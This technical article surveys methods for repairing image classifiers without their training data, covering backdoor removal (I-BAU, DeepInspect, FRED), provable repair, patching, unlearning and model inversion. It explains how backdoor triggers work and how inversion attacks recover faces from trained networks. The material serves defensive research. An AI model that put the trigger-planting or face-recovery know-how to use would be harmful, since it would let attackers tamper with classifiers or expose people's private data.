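# Repairing a neural network without its original training data

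## Why repairing a network usually takes labelled examples

Repairing a neural network means correcting a known fault after training, by changing some of the network's parameters or adding new parts, while preserving everything it already did correctly. Most repair methods need examples with known right answers, and the original training data are the obvious source. Those data are often no longer available, so researchers use a *substitute set* of examples that they reconstruct from the network itself, generate with a second network, or borrow from another source. How well a substitute set works depends on what the repair needs from its examples.

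Most of this research concerns classifiers. A classifier f_θ takes an input x, such as a photograph, and returns a score for each class. Its prediction is the class with the highest score. The weights θ are the numbers that training adjusts. Training uses labelled examples, each a pair (x, y) of an input and its correct class, and a loss L(f_θ(x), y), which is small when the correct class gets a high score and large when it does not. Gradient descent computes how a small change in each weight would affect the mean loss over the training set, moves all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers it, and repeats.

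Such a network can have several kinds of fault. A *backdoor* is a hidden rule that an attacker plants during training, typically by adding images that carry a particular pattern, the *trigger*, and labelling them with a class of the attacker's choice. The trained network behaves normally until an input carries the trigger, and then it returns that class. For example, a sticker can make a road-sign classifier label a stop sign as a speed limit (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2021, *Adversarial Unlearning of Backdoors via Implicit Hypergradient*). An *adversarial example* is an ordinary input that somebody has altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that the prediction changes. It requires no tampering with the training. A network may also need *unlearning*, which removes the influence of particular training data, even if it classifies those data correctly. *PRUNE* (Li, Wang and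 colleagues, 2025) cites as a motivation the right to be forgotten in European data protection law, under which people can demand the erasure of their records and of the records' influence on a trained network.

### What the examples do

A repair uses examples to find the fault, correct it, preserve all other behaviour, and measure the result. *An Experience Report on Regression-Free Repair of Deep Neural Network Model* (Nakagawa, Tokumoto and colleagues, 2025), a case study from Fujitsu, shows all four uses. The team worked on a classifier that sorts photographs of cars into seven classes, and tried to improve it on particular kinds of picture, such as partly hidden cars. To find the fault, their tool ranked weights by their influence on the images the network got wrong and on those it got right, then selected the weights that mattered only for the wrong ones. To correct the fault while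 preserving other behaviour, a search procedure tried new values for those weights and scored each attempt by the share of failed images it corrected and the share of previously correct images that stayed correct. The team took the previously correct images from the training data and measured the result on separate test images.

Preserving what the network already got right turned out to be the hard part. The Fujitsu study separates a loose requirement, that overall accuracy must not fall, from a strict one, that no single image may go from right to wrong. Over 66 settings with ten runs each, the team met the loose requirement for partly hidden cars but never the strict one. For pictures sorted by front and back view they met both, but the improvement was small. When they applied the strict requirement to training and test images together, the number of repaired images fell to one or none.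 They add that suppressing such losses on unknown data is inherently difficult, since a repair can only use the data in hand.

Correcting a fault requires labels because the repairer has to know what the output should have been. Finding a fault requires them when the fault consists of wrong answers, since somebody must separate the images the network got right from those it got wrong. Labels aren't needed when the fault is an inconsistency. If two nearly identical images get different predictions, the network has an adversarial weakness whatever the right class is. In unlearning, the deletion request already identifies the data. Holding is the least demanding job. Li and colleagues define it as keeping the repaired network's predictions as close as possible to those of the original network. This comparison uses no true labels, and it works wherever the original network was right.

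Evaluating a backdoor repair requires two measurements. *Clean accuracy* is the share of untampered test inputs that the network classifies correctly, and computing it requires labelled test data. *Attack success rate* is how often the network assigns inputs containing the trigger to the attacker's target class, and computing it requires knowing the trigger and the target class. A researcher who planted the backdoor knows both, but a company that has downloaded a suspicious network knows neither, so in practice it can at best measure clean accuracy.

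### One formula for many backdoor repairs

Zeng and colleagues wrote backdoor removal as a single optimisation problem over a small set of n clean, labelled examples:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\max_{\|\delta\|\le C}\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta),\,y_i\big)$$

Chen, Zeng and colleagues (2022), in *Turning a Curse into a Blessing*, use the same formula as a common framework for a range of earlier removal methods. The inner step of the formula, trigger synthesis, keeps the weights fixed and searches for one pattern δ, no larger than the bound C, that raises the mean loss as far as possible when added to every example. A real trigger has this property, so the search should find the trigger or a pattern with the same effect. The defender does not know the attacker's class, so the search pushes the network away from the right label rather than towards that class. The outer step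 then unlearns the trigger by changing the weights so that the examples get their right labels even with δ added.

The formula resembles adversarial training, the standard way of hardening a network against adversarial examples. The difference is that all inputs share one perturbation δ instead of each having its own, because a trigger has to work on any image.

Simply alternating between the two steps works badly. When Zeng and colleagues tried it over 20 runs, the attack success rate fell erratically and ended at very different values, partly because simple alternation does not account for how the worst pattern changes whenever the weights change. Their own method, I-BAU (Implicit Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning), does. In each round it starts δ at zero, improves it for a few steps, and then computes a gradient for the weights with two parts. The direct part is the effect of the weights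 on the loss with δ held fixed. The indirect part is the effect of δ on the loss multiplied by the rate at which δ would change with the weights. Computing that rate exactly would require inverting an enormous matrix of second derivatives, so I-BAU approximates it with a few rounds of an iterative solver.

To show how many clean examples repair takes, the table gives results for one attack, a watermark trigger, on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then attack success rate, in percent. Before any repair, the network had a clean accuracy of 84.9% and an attack success rate of 100.0%. Neural Cleanse is an older method that synthesises a trigger for each class separately. Neural Attention Distillation fine-tunes the network, guided by a teacher network.

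| Clean examples | I-BAU | Neural Cleanse | Neural Attention Distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 82.2 / 7.0 | 78.4 / 6.5 | 46.8 / 7.1 |
| 500 | 80.1 / 5.2 | 78.2 / 25.7 | 38.5 / 9.1 |
| 100 | 76.9 / 4.0 | 84.1 / 99.9 | 36.1 / 5.8 |

With only 100 examples, the methods fail in different ways. Neural Cleanse no longer finds the trigger, so it leaves both the accuracy and the backdoor intact. Neural Attention Distillation removes the backdoor but also most of the network's usefulness. I-BAU still removes the backdoor, but clean accuracy falls by eight points. The theory is consistent with these results. For linear classifiers, Zeng and colleagues prove a bound on the errors that unseen inputs with a trigger can cause after the repair. The margin in that bound is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of examples, so cutting them from 2,500 to 100 makes the margin five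 times as wide.

However, a defence can lower a network's clean accuracy even when there is no backdoor to remove. In *TARE*, Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026) ran the same defences on a twin network trained with the same recipe and random seed but no working backdoor. On a standard benchmark attack, seven of the eight defences also lowered the twin's accuracy, by between 0.13 points (plain fine-tuning) and 5.70 points (I-BAU). I-BAU lowered the twin's accuracy more than the poisoned network's. The loss can be smaller with more data. Fine-pruning, which removes neurons and then fine-tunes, lowered the accuracy of a network without a backdoor by 3.79 points when it had 1% of the clean data and by 0.28 points when it had all of it. These results are for small image classifiers, but they suggest that much of the damage comes from modifying a network with too few examples, whether or not it has a backdoor.

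### A repair with two weights

A small case shows why keeping a network's other behaviour unchanged takes examples. A linear classifier with weights w = (1, 0) gives an input (x₁, x₂) the score w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and chooses between two classes by the sign of the score. The input (1, 2) scores 1 but should score −1. The smallest correction, in Euclidean length, adds (−0.4, −0.8) to the weights and gives w = (0.6, −0.8). The score on (1, 2) is now 0.6 − 1.6 = −1.

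However, this repair lowers the score of the input (1, 1) from 1 to −0.2, so the classifier now gets wrong an input it used to get right. This happened because the calculation included no condition on (1, 1). If the repairer adds the condition that (1, 1) must keep its score of 1, the two equations w₁ + 2w₂ = −1 and w₁ + w₂ = 1 have exactly one solution, w = (3, −2), and this classifier gets both inputs right. The second repair changes the weights about three times as much as the first (2.83 against 0.89) but changes the classifier's behaviour less, and the repairer needed the example (1, 1) to find it.

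*Fine-tuning* has the same problem, with far more weights. It continues gradient descent on a small new set, such as the faulty inputs with their correct labels. Because this fits the weights only to the new examples, the network may lose some of what it learned from the larger original set. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2021), in *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, call this loss *drawdown* and measure it as the fall in accuracy on inputs unlike the repaired ones.

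The direct remedy would be to retrain on the original data together with the corrected inputs, so that the original examples preserve what the network already does correctly. This is slow and, as Sotoudeh and Thakur explain, often impossible. The data may be private medical records or valuable intellectual property, or somebody may have lost it. Privacy rules also require companies to delete personal data regularly and on request, so a company may have little left by the time it finds a fault. Chen and colleagues add that many users download networks from platforms such as TensorFlow Hub, which often do not publish the training data.

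### What faulty inputs alone can guarantee

Provable repair, a method by Sotoudeh and Thakur, goes part of the way towards repairing a network with only the faulty inputs. It starts with two identical copies of the network. One copy determines which neurons are active for a given input, and the other computes the output using that activity pattern. If the repairer edits a single layer of the second copy, the output depends linearly on the edits, so a requirement such as "this image must get its right class" becomes a set of linear inequalities. A standard solver then finds the smallest edit that satisfies all of them, or proves that no edit to that layer can. This is the two-weight calculation with many more weights, except that the size of an edit is the sum of the absolute changes or the largest of them.

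For networks made of piecewise-linear units, the guarantee can cover infinitely many inputs. In one experiment, the repaired network had to give the right answer for every degree of fog between a clear handwritten digit and a foggy one. Such a network is exactly linear within certain regions, so imposing the inequalities at the corners of those regions is enough.

In their main test, Sotoudeh and Thakur repaired SqueezeNet, an image classifier with about 730,000 weights, on 752 photographs that networks commonly misclassify. The network classified 18.6% of these correctly before repair and 100% after either provable repair or fine-tuning. Drawdown, measured on about 500 ordinary photographs, was 5.3% for provable repair and 13.4% or 15.4% for fine-tuning, depending on the settings. Fine-tuning only one layer and stopping early caused no drawdown, but the network still misclassified about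 four in five of the 752 photographs.

This is a clear advantage for provable repair, but the repair set included images that the network already classified correctly as well as faulty inputs, and the correct ones helped preserve its behaviour. The 5.3% figure is also for the best layer the researchers tried, which they identified by its drawdown on the ordinary photographs. Someone without such photographs could only follow their rule of thumb that later layers are safer.

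The experiment with foggy digits raises a similar doubt about fine-tuning, because the results depended on the learning rate. With 100 pairs of digits, fine-tuning caused a drawdown of 31.4% at one learning rate and 3.2% at another. At the second rate, it also improved accuracy on new foggy digits by 60 points, compared with 43 to 46 for provable repair. So fine-tuning can be the better method if the repairer has held-out examples to choose a good learning rate.

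Patch-based repair leaves the network's original weights unchanged. *Patch Synthesis for Property Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Chi, Ma and colleagues, 2024) presents PatchPro, which takes pairs of a clean image and an adversarial version of it. It defines a small box around each clean image, within which every pixel may vary by up to a set amount, and trains a small extra network, called a patch, for that box. For any input inside the box, PatchPro adds the patch's output to the original network's output. During training, verification software computes an upper bound on how far any wrong class could outscore the right one anywhere in the box. Once training pushes that bound below zero, no attack within the box can succeed.

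On classifiers of handwritten digits, PatchPro had a drawdown of zero in every test. Sotoudeh and Thakur's method, tested alongside it, had a drawdown of between less than one point and 77 points, depending on the network, the number of repaired images and the size of the box. Chi and colleagues credit PatchPro's design for the zero, because a patch doesn't affect other inputs until the system assigns it to them. But the system does assign patches to other inputs, to try to protect them too. It chooses the patches for the class that the original network predicts, and no proof covers the result. On large networks, verification takes too much computation, so PatchPro uses boxes that it estimates from sampled attacks, and the guarantee no longer holds even for the images in the repair set.

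Li and colleagues apply patches to unlearning, with only the forget set (the data to be removed) as input. Each patch makes the network misclassify a record, and a second component confines the effect to a small region around it. After 300 deletions from a CIFAR-10 classifier, accuracy fell by 89.8 points on the deleted images and by 3.0 points on test images. When they instead retrained a network from scratch without the deleted images, its accuracy on those images fell by only 9.7 points, because it could still generalise from similar pictures. Li and colleagues defend misclassification as the criterion for unlearning on the ground that an outside auditor can check it with a few queries, which retraining does not allow. This is an advantage for enforcement, but meeting the criterion does not make a network behave like one that never trained on the deleted images.

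In all of this work, the proofs cover only listed inputs or small regions around them. The drawdown figures come from labelled test sets, so a repairer who has only faulty inputs cannot produce them.

### Degrees of missing data

How much a repairer can do also depends on what is missing. In the extreme case, the repairer has only the network and no data. Every example then has to come from the network or from a generator, for instance by model inversion, which searches for inputs that the network assigns to a chosen class. The repairer chooses the label of such an example, so no separate labelling is needed, but there are no independent data for checking the repair.

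A few labelled examples can help more than their number suggests. Chen and colleagues treat having one clean image per class as a separate case, in which the real images are used to guide the reconstruction of more. Accuracy is still hard to measure with so few examples. A hundred test images can measure an accuracy near 90% only to within about six points either way, which is roughly the size of the drop in accuracy that provable repair caused on SqueezeNet. Any image used in the repair also can't be used for testing.

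Even a large set of unlabelled data may not be enough to repair a network. A hospital, for example, may have thousands of new scans that no doctor has labelled. The network's own predictions can serve as labels to preserve its behaviour, provided that no scan contains a backdoor trigger, but they also preserve its errors. Without correct labels, engineers can measure how often the original and repaired networks agree, but not how often either is right.

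Data from another source may come with labels and in any quantity, but it is out-of-distribution. The images may come from other cameras or show other people, and the classes may not match. The source may or may not have been part of the network's training. A repair that preserves the network's behaviour on these images may still change its behaviour on the original kind of input.

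## Recovering training examples from the network's own outputs

A repairer who has the network but no training data can make a substitute set by model inversion, which adjusts an image while keeping the network's weights fixed. The repairer chooses a class t and fills an image with random noise. Gradient descent then changes the pixels in small steps to raise the probability the network assigns to t, until it is close to 100%. The finished image already has the label t, and starting from new noise gives another image of the same class.

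Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart (2015), in *Model Inversion Attacks that Exploit Confidence Information and Basic Countermeasures*, used this procedure as a privacy attack, to recover a person's face from a network that recognises it. Chen, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *DeepInspect*, adopted it for backdoor repair and state the quantity to minimise as

$$c(x) = 1 - f(x;t) + \mathrm{AuxInfo}(x)$$

Here f(x;t) is the network's confidence that x belongs to class t. AuxInfo is an optional penalty based on anything the repairer knows about the data, such as the fact that neighbouring pixels usually have similar values.

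Fredrikson and colleagues tested the attack on photographs of 40 people, with seven training pictures of each. They used no auxiliary term and started from all-zero pixels instead of noise. Crowd workers then tried to match each reconstruction to one of five photographs, and could answer that the person was absent. For the simplest network, which had no hidden layers, the workers were correct about 75% of the time. Two networks with hidden layers produced fainter or blurrier faces, and the workers were less accurate, though they still did at least twice as well as guessing.

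### Why confidence alone does not determine the data

Inversion can reach high confidence while leaving noise in part of the input. Suppose a network has two inputs and its confidence in a class is p = σ(w·x), where σ(s) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ) and the weights are w = (1, 0). The gradient of p with respect to the input is p(1 − p)w, so its second component is always zero. If inversion starts from the noise (0, 0.5), where the confidence is 50%, every step changes only the first coordinate. At (5, 0.5) the confidence is 99.3%, but the second coordinate is still the starting noise.

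Suppose that the real examples of this class lie around (2, 3). The network's confidence there is 88.1%, lower than at (5, 0.5), so inversion produces (5, 0.5) rather than a typical real example. Even a search that started at (2, 3) would move away from it. If fine-tuning changed the weights to (1, −1), the confidence at (2, 3) would fall to 26.9%, and the network would misclassify the real examples. But the confidence at (5, 0.5) would still be 98.9%, so the repairer would notice nothing wrong.

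Inversion may recover little of the training data. In *Dreaming to Distill*, Yin, Molchanov and colleagues (2019) made images from ResNet-50, a network trained on the 1,000 classes of the ImageNet photograph collection. They used DeepDream, an inversion method that penalises large pixel values and abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels. ResNet-50 classified all of the images as intended, but ResNet-18, a smaller network of the same family, did so for only 28.0% of them, and VGG-11, an older design, for 6.7%. Both had learned the same classes, so most of the features that led ResNet-50 to classify the images as intended were peculiar to that network.

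### DeepInspect

In 2022, Chen, Zeng and colleagues knew of only one earlier attempt to remove backdoors with inverted images, DeepInspect. It uses the images first to detect a backdoor and then to remove it.

DeepInspect begins by inverting the network for every class, which gives a small labelled substitute set. In the timing tests this was five images per class. It then trains a generator G(z, t), which takes a random vector z and a class t and produces a pattern of the same size as an image. The pattern should work as a trigger: when DeepInspect adds it to any inverted image x, the network under inspection should return class t. Training changes the generator and leaves the network fixed. The loss has three terms:

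$$L = L_{\text{trigger}} + \gamma_1 L_{\text{GAN}} + \gamma_2 L_{\text{pert}}$$

The first loss term is high when the network does not assign x + G(z, t) to class t. The second is the usual loss for training a generator against a critic, with the inspected network as the critic. The third penalises a pattern whose total absolute pixel change exceeds a threshold. Chen, Fu and colleagues chose the weights γ₁ and γ₂ so that the generated triggers succeeded at least 95% of the time. Because t is an input to the generator, one training run covers all classes, whereas Neural Cleanse runs a separate trigger search for each class.

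A generator of this kind finds working patterns even for a network without a backdoor, since for every class, some change will push an image into it. DeepInspect therefore compares the sizes of the patterns. A backdoor lets a small change move an image into the attacker's class, so the pattern for that class should be unusually small. The test takes the median size over all classes and measures how far each class below the median lies from it. The median of these distances, multiplied by 1.4826, estimates the standard deviation. A class counts as suspicious if its pattern size is more than two of these estimated standard deviations below the overall median.

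For example, suppose ten classes have trigger sizes of 30, 92, 94, 96, 98, 100, 102, 104, 106 and 108. The overall median is 99, and the five smaller sizes are 69, 7, 5, 3 and 1 below it. The median distance is 5, so one unit is 7.4. The smallest size is 9.3 units below the median and the next smallest is 0.9 units below, so the test flags only the class whose trigger size is 30.

Chen, Fu and colleagues tried this on five backdoored networks and their clean counterparts. The test flagged every backdoored network and no clean one. If trigger sizes followed a normal distribution, about 2.3% of classes would fall below the cutoff by chance, or about 23 classes in a clean network with 1,000. The absence of false alarms therefore depends on how trigger sizes were distributed in these networks, and the cutoff doesn't guarantee it in other networks.

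The test also relies on the attacker's target class standing out from the others. The researchers planted a backdoor that made a ten-class digit classifier classify triggered images as a random member of a set of classes. DeepInspect detected the backdoor for sets of three and five classes but missed it for a set of seven. Neural Cleanse missed it for all three sets, but it is designed for real images and had to use the same inverted ones as DeepInspect. With clean data, the two methods performed comparably.

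To repair the network, DeepInspect generates triggers for the suspicious class and adds them to 15% of the inverted images, which keep their original labels. It mixes these with the inverted set and fine-tunes the network for ten epochs, using another 10% of the inverted images to choose settings such as the learning rate. The method follows the trigger-synthesis and unlearning scheme in the previous section, except that it uses a generator to produce many triggers and needs no real images. The table gives the results in percent.

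| Network | Clean accuracy, before → after | Attack success rate, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, 10 classes | 98.8 → 99.1 | 100.0 → 7.4 |
| Traffic signs, 43 classes | 96.1 → 97.1 | 98.9 → 8.8 |
| ResNet-18, 1,000 classes (right class among top five) | 85.9 → 86.6 | 98.3 → 9.4 |
| Faces, 2,622 classes, square trigger | 70.8 → 70.1 | 99.9 → 9.7 |
| Faces, 2,622 classes, watermark trigger | 71.4 → 70.9 | 97.4 → 8.9 |

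Clean accuracy barely changed, and in three networks it rose. The backdoors became much weaker but did not disappear. In a face classifier with 2,622 classes, the attack still succeeded 9.7% of the time, though a classifier with no backdoor should hardly ever confuse other people with one particular person. Chen, Fu and colleagues could reduce the rate to about 3% by using clean data instead of the inverted images.

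These figures come from two kinds of attack, both with fixed triggers. Chen, Zeng and colleagues later found that inverted images of this kind look like noise and that even the most advanced removal method performs poorly with them. The images may not need to be as realistic for finding a trigger as for preserving the network's behaviour. A trigger has to work on any image, so it can be found using noise, but the two-weight example shows how a repair can preserve the network's answers on reconstructed inputs while changing them on real ones.

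### What the black-box claim assumes

Chen, Fu and colleagues describe DeepInspect as a black-box method, meaning the defender can query the network but can't see inside it. They assume the defender knows the input size and the number of classes, and receives confidence scores for any input. They therefore suggest that an outside service could inspect a network through its public interface.

However, inversion and generator training both follow gradients, which confidence scores don't contain. Someone with the weights can compute the derivative for every pixel in one backward pass, but someone who can only send queries has to estimate the gradient from the network's answers to altered inputs. *DeepInspect* describes no procedure for this. Fredrikson and colleagues tried a standard numerical approximation, which took about two queries per pixel for each gradient. At 70 milliseconds a query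 and 10,304 pixels per face image, one step took roughly 24 minutes. They estimated that one experiment on either network with hidden layers would take 50 to 80 days. The largest images in DeepInspect's tests have 150,528 values, so the same approximation would need about 300,000 queries per step.

The owner of the interface can also block the attack by rounding the scores. When Fredrikson and colleagues rounded them to the nearest 0.05, the reconstructed face was no longer recognisable, and at 0.1 they obtained no image. Even without rounding, only detection could be black-box, because the final repair changes the weights. *TRIGS* (Hussein, Janakiraman and AbdAlmageed, 2024) accordingly describes DeepInspect as a method for a defender who has the trained model but no clean data, and credits later work with handling the case where the defender can only query the model.

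Later work has replaced DeepInspect as a detector. *Black-Box Detection of Backdoor Attacks With Limited Information and Data* (Dong, Yang and colleagues, 2021) detects backdoors using only queries to the model. *AEVA* (2021) needs only the predicted class, without scores, and estimates gradients by random sampling, but it is sensitive to large triggers and to backdoors with several target classes. *DeBackdoor* (2025) searches for triggers without gradients, using simulated annealing, which tries random changes and sometimes accepts a worse candidate to avoid getting stuck.

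Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2022), who include members of the DeepInspect team, report in *An Adaptive Black-box Backdoor Detection Method for Deep Neural Networks* that DeepInspect's running time grows significantly for large models. Their replacement tests polygons of varying shape, colour, size and position, and a list of photo filters, on clean example images. It is faster but needs some real data, though not the original training set.

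Hussein and colleagues still use inversion, but to detect backdoors rather than to repair the network. They create images that maximise or minimise the score of each class and treat the collection as a fingerprint of the network. A second classifier, trained on networks known to be clean or backdoored, then uses the fingerprint to judge whether the network has a backdoor. The images don't have to resemble the training data, as long as a backdoor leaves a recognisable trace in them. Repair is more demanding because its images have to stand in for the training data.

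### Statistics stored in the network

Other information in the network can help make inverted images more like the training data. Many image networks have batch-normalisation layers. During training, such a layer takes the values that each feature detector, or channel, produces over a batch of images, subtracts their mean and divides by their standard deviation. It also keeps running averages of the means and variances for use after training. Anyone who downloads the network receives these averages, which summarise how the training images looked at many levels, from edges and colours to parts of objects.

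DeepInversion, the method of Yin and colleagues, optimises a whole batch of images at once. To the classification loss and DeepDream's penalties it adds a term that compares the batch with the stored averages:

$$R_{\text{feature}}(\hat{x}) = \sum_{l}\big\|\mu_l(\hat{x}) - \mathrm{BN}_l(\text{mean})\big\|_2 + \sum_{l}\big\|\sigma_l^2(\hat{x}) - \mathrm{BN}_l(\text{variance})\big\|_2$$

Here μ_l and σ_l² are the channel means and variances that the new images x̂ produce at layer l, and BN_l holds the values from training. In the two-weight example, a normalisation layer at the input would have stored the average of the second coordinate. If that average was 3, a batch whose second coordinate stayed at 0.5 would incur a penalty, and gradient descent would move the coordinate towards 3 even though this does not change the confidence. The stored means and variances are pooled across all classes,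 and because they are computed separately for each channel, they do not determine which features occur in the same image.

The extra term made the inverted images much more useful for distillation, in which a new student network learns to match the original's outputs. In one test by Yin and colleagues, the original network classified CIFAR-10 with 95.4% accuracy. Its student reached 13.6% with images optimised for confidence alone, 30.0% with DeepDream's penalties and 91.4% with the stored statistics. A variant called Adaptive DeepInversion raised this to 93.3% by also favouring images for which the original and the student give different outputs, so that new batches cover what the student has not yet learned. Other networks also classified the ImageNet images more accurately, and VGG-11 now correctly classified 80.1% of those made from ResNet-50.

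Two further experiments come closer to repair. In the first, Yin and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 to recognize 200 bird species in addition to its 1,000 ImageNet classes, and used inverted images to preserve its accuracy on the old classes. That accuracy was 65.5%, compared with 56.0% with DeepDream images and 68.1% with the same number of real ones, so the inverted images gave most of the benefit of real data. But when the old and new classes resembled each other, DeepInversion did no better than an earlier method that uses no images of the old classes. This limitation could matter for repair, which often has to separate similar inputs.

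In the second experiment, the researchers damaged a ResNet-50 by removing some of its filters, then fine-tuned it to match the outputs of the intact network, which had an accuracy of 76.1%. When they removed a fifth of the filters, fine-tuning restored accuracy to 74.9% with 100,000 real ImageNet images, 73.3% with images from Adaptive DeepInversion and 73.8% with unlabelled everyday photographs from another collection, MS COCO. When they removed half, accuracy recovered to 69.8%, 60.7% and 66.0% respectively. The inverted images did worse than both sets of real photographs, and the gap was larger when more filters were removed.

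The standard procedure took 2,800 GPU-hours to produce 215,000 ImageNet-sized images. Starting at low resolution and then enlarging the images reduced this to about 260 GPU-hours.

Some networks do not have these statistics. Older designs such as the original VGG have no normalisation layers, and vision transformers generally use layer normalisation, which calculates a fresh mean and variance for each input and stores neither. Engineers also often merge batch-normalisation layers into the neighbouring weights to make a finished network faster, and the statistics can't be recovered from the result. A defender who can only send queries can't see them either. Running a few real images through the network gives an estimate of the same means and variances. When Yin and colleagues tested such estimates on CIFAR-10 using Adaptive DeepInversion, the student reached 90.5% accuracy with estimates from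 100 original images and 84.3% with estimates from a single image, compared with 90.7% with the stored statistics.

For backdoor repair, researchers have since largely moved from adjusting pixels to adjusting the input of a generator already trained on other images. The generator supplies knowledge of what realistic images look like, and the method works whether or not the network being repaired has batch-normalisation layers.

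## Generated images and the stability a repair needs from them

### Searching through a generator

A generator G trained on photographs of faces turns most values of its random input, the latent vector z, into something that looks like a face. A search over z is therefore much less likely to end in noise than a search over pixels. *The Secret Revealer* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2019) used this idea for a privacy attack called generative model inversion (GMI).

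GMI first trains the generator, G, on public images of the same general kind as the private training data, such as faces collected from the internet. These images need no labels and don't have to show anyone in the private data. A second network, the discriminator D, learns to score real images higher than generated ones, while G learns to produce images that score highly. Together they form a generative adversarial network (GAN). The training also rewards G when images made from different latent vectors produce different internal features in the network under attack. Without this reward, that network might respond to all the generated images in nearly the same way, and the search would have little to guide it.

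GMI then keeps G and D fixed and adjusts only the latent vector, by gradient descent:

$$\hat{z}=\arg\min_{z}\;\underbrace{-D(G(z))}_{L_{\text{prior}}}\;+\;\lambda\,\underbrace{\big(-\log f(G(z);t)\big)}_{L_{\text{cl}}}$$

As before, f(x;t) is the network's confidence that x belongs to class t. The first term penalises unrealistic images, and the second penalises images that the network does not assign to t. Zhang and colleagues set λ to 100, ran 1,500 steps from each of five random starting points, and kept the result with the lowest class loss.

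GMI was tested on networks that recognise 1,000 people, using a generator trained on photographs of other people. A separate face classifier, which was 96% accurate on the same 1,000 people, was then used to identify the reconstructions. It identified between 28% and 46% of the faces from GMI, depending on the attacked network. It identified none from pixel inversion, even though the attacked networks classified those images as intended. It also identified none when the generator was used without the attacked network, so the information about identity must have come from the network.

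The public images do not have to contain the classes being reconstructed. With a generator trained on the digits 0 to 4, GMI reconstructed the digits 5 to 9 with 80% accuracy, compared with 40% for pixel inversion. For chest X-rays of diseases absent from the public set, the figures were 71% and 14%. Reducing the public set from 1,000 people to 100 lowered accuracy by at most seven points, but switching to a different collection of faces, many of them in sunglasses, lowered it by 21 to 30 points. Rotating and cropping those pictures to match reduced the loss to between 7 and 15 points.

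GMI used images of 64 by 64 pixels. *Privacy Leakage on DNNs* (2024), a survey of inversion attacks, lists successors that use larger images and better generators, including StyleGAN2 and diffusion models. These successors mostly aim for greater realism, which a privacy attack needs because somebody has to recognise the result.

### Realistic images are not enough

Chen and colleagues made two substitute image sets for a backdoored traffic-sign classifier, one with GMI and one with a StyleGAN generator, a method they call GMI+. They used each set to repair the classifier with I-BAU, the trigger-synthesis and unlearning method from the first section. The GMI+ images looked almost perfect, but after repair with them, the average attack success rate was more than ten times as high as after repair with real training images, and it varied a great deal between runs.

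Chen and colleagues attribute the gap to a difference in stability. On real training images, small changes to the image have little effect on the network's output, and small changes to the weights have little effect on its loss. The output and the loss were both less stable on the generated images.

**Changes to the image.** I-BAU starts its search from a blank pattern and looks for one that raises the loss on all examples at once. The trigger can do this, but so can universal adversarial perturbations, which change a network's predictions on many images and have nothing to do with the backdoor. If a small perturbation of this kind can change the predictions on the substitute set, the search is likely to find it before the trigger. The repair then makes the network resistant to that perturbation and leaves the backdoor in place.

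The size of the synthesised pattern gives an indication of this problem. Its norm was 41.4 with real images, 32.2 with GMI and 35.7 with GMI+, so the more realistic images closed only part of the gap. To improve stability directly, Chen and colleagues added a data-perturbation loss to the GMI objective:

$$L_{\text{dp}}(z,\delta)=-\,\mathrm{CosSim}\big(f_\theta(G(z)),\,f_\theta(G(z)+\delta)\big)$$

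The cosine similarity of two lists of class scores is 1 when they are proportional, so the loss is lowest when adding δ leaves the relative scores unchanged. In a first test, δ was random noise. Raising the weight of this loss term from 10 to 100 and then 1,000 reduced the attack success rate after repair from 27% to 8% and then 2%. Clean accuracy was 75%, 82% and 72%, with no steady trend.

Training usually continues until the loss on the training images can hardly fall any further, so its gradient with respect to the weights is close to zero. For 90% of the real images, the absolute values of this gradient's components added up to no more than 0.001. These sums varied more for the generated images, and the GMI images had larger gradients. Fine-tuning on an image with a large gradient changes the weights considerably, even if the network already classifies the image correctly.

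The two-weight classifier from the previous section shows how this can cause forgetting. Its confidence in a class is p = σ(w·x), with w = (1, 0), and the gradient of the loss −log p with respect to the weights is −(1 − p)x. Suppose the substitute set contains (0.5, 3), which the classifier gets right with 62% confidence. One gradient step with a learning rate of 1 changes the weights to (1.19, 1.13). The score of the input (2, −3) drops from 2 to −1.02, so the classifier now gets it wrong. If the substitute example is (5, 3) instead, the confidence is 99.3% and the same step changes the weights only to (1.03, 0.02), so (2, −3) still scores about 2.

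Chen and colleagues therefore added a second term, the model-perturbation loss, which is the size of this gradient:

$$L_{\text{mp}}(z)=\big\|\nabla_\theta L(f_\theta(G(z)),y)\big\|_1$$

With this term alone, at the same three weights, clean accuracy after repair was 94%, 96% and 97%. The attack success rate stayed between 37% and 49%, so preserving the network's behaviour did not solve the problem of finding the trigger.

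### How FRED combines the two

FRED, the complete method of Chen and colleagues, uses both losses. It also replaces the random noise with the most damaging pattern it can find for a whole batch of 40 generated images. The pattern and the images depend on each other, because the best pattern changes whenever the images do. An exact solution would require generating a new batch for every candidate pattern. FRED alternates between them instead, starting with random latent vectors and a blank δ. Each of its 4,500 iterations has three steps:

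1. Take a trial step that changes the latent vectors to reduce L_dp under the current δ.
2. Change δ to increase L_dp on the images from the trial step, so that the new pattern works even after the images have adapted to the old one.
3. Go back to the latent vectors from before the trial step and change them to reduce the total loss under the new δ.

The total loss is

$$L_{\text{total}}=L_{\text{prior}}+\lambda_1L_{\text{cl}}+\lambda_2L_{\text{mp}}+\lambda_3L_{\text{con}}+\lambda_4L_{\text{dp}}$$

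L_con applies only when the repairer has some real images. Chen and colleagues fixed the other weights but chose λ₂ separately for each task, picking the value with the smallest sum of the losses. Choosing λ₂ this way needs no real images, unlike choosing the learning rate in many other repairs. With FRED's images, the synthesised trigger had a norm of 39.2, close to the 41.4 obtained with real images.

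An ablation study, which adds the terms separately, tested what each contributes. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then attack success rate, in percent.

| Images used for the repair | Traffic signs, square trigger | Faces, watermark trigger |
|---|---|---|
| No repair | 98.8 / 100.0 | 92.2 / 100.0 |
| GMI | 86.5 / 10.1 | 70.5 / 26.1 |
| GMI with L_mp | 92.7 / 8.6 | 72.3 / 3.3 |
| GMI with L_dp | 89.3 / 8.3 | 70.6 / 1.6 |
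| GMI with both | 94.5 / 5.9 | 83.5 / 2.9 |

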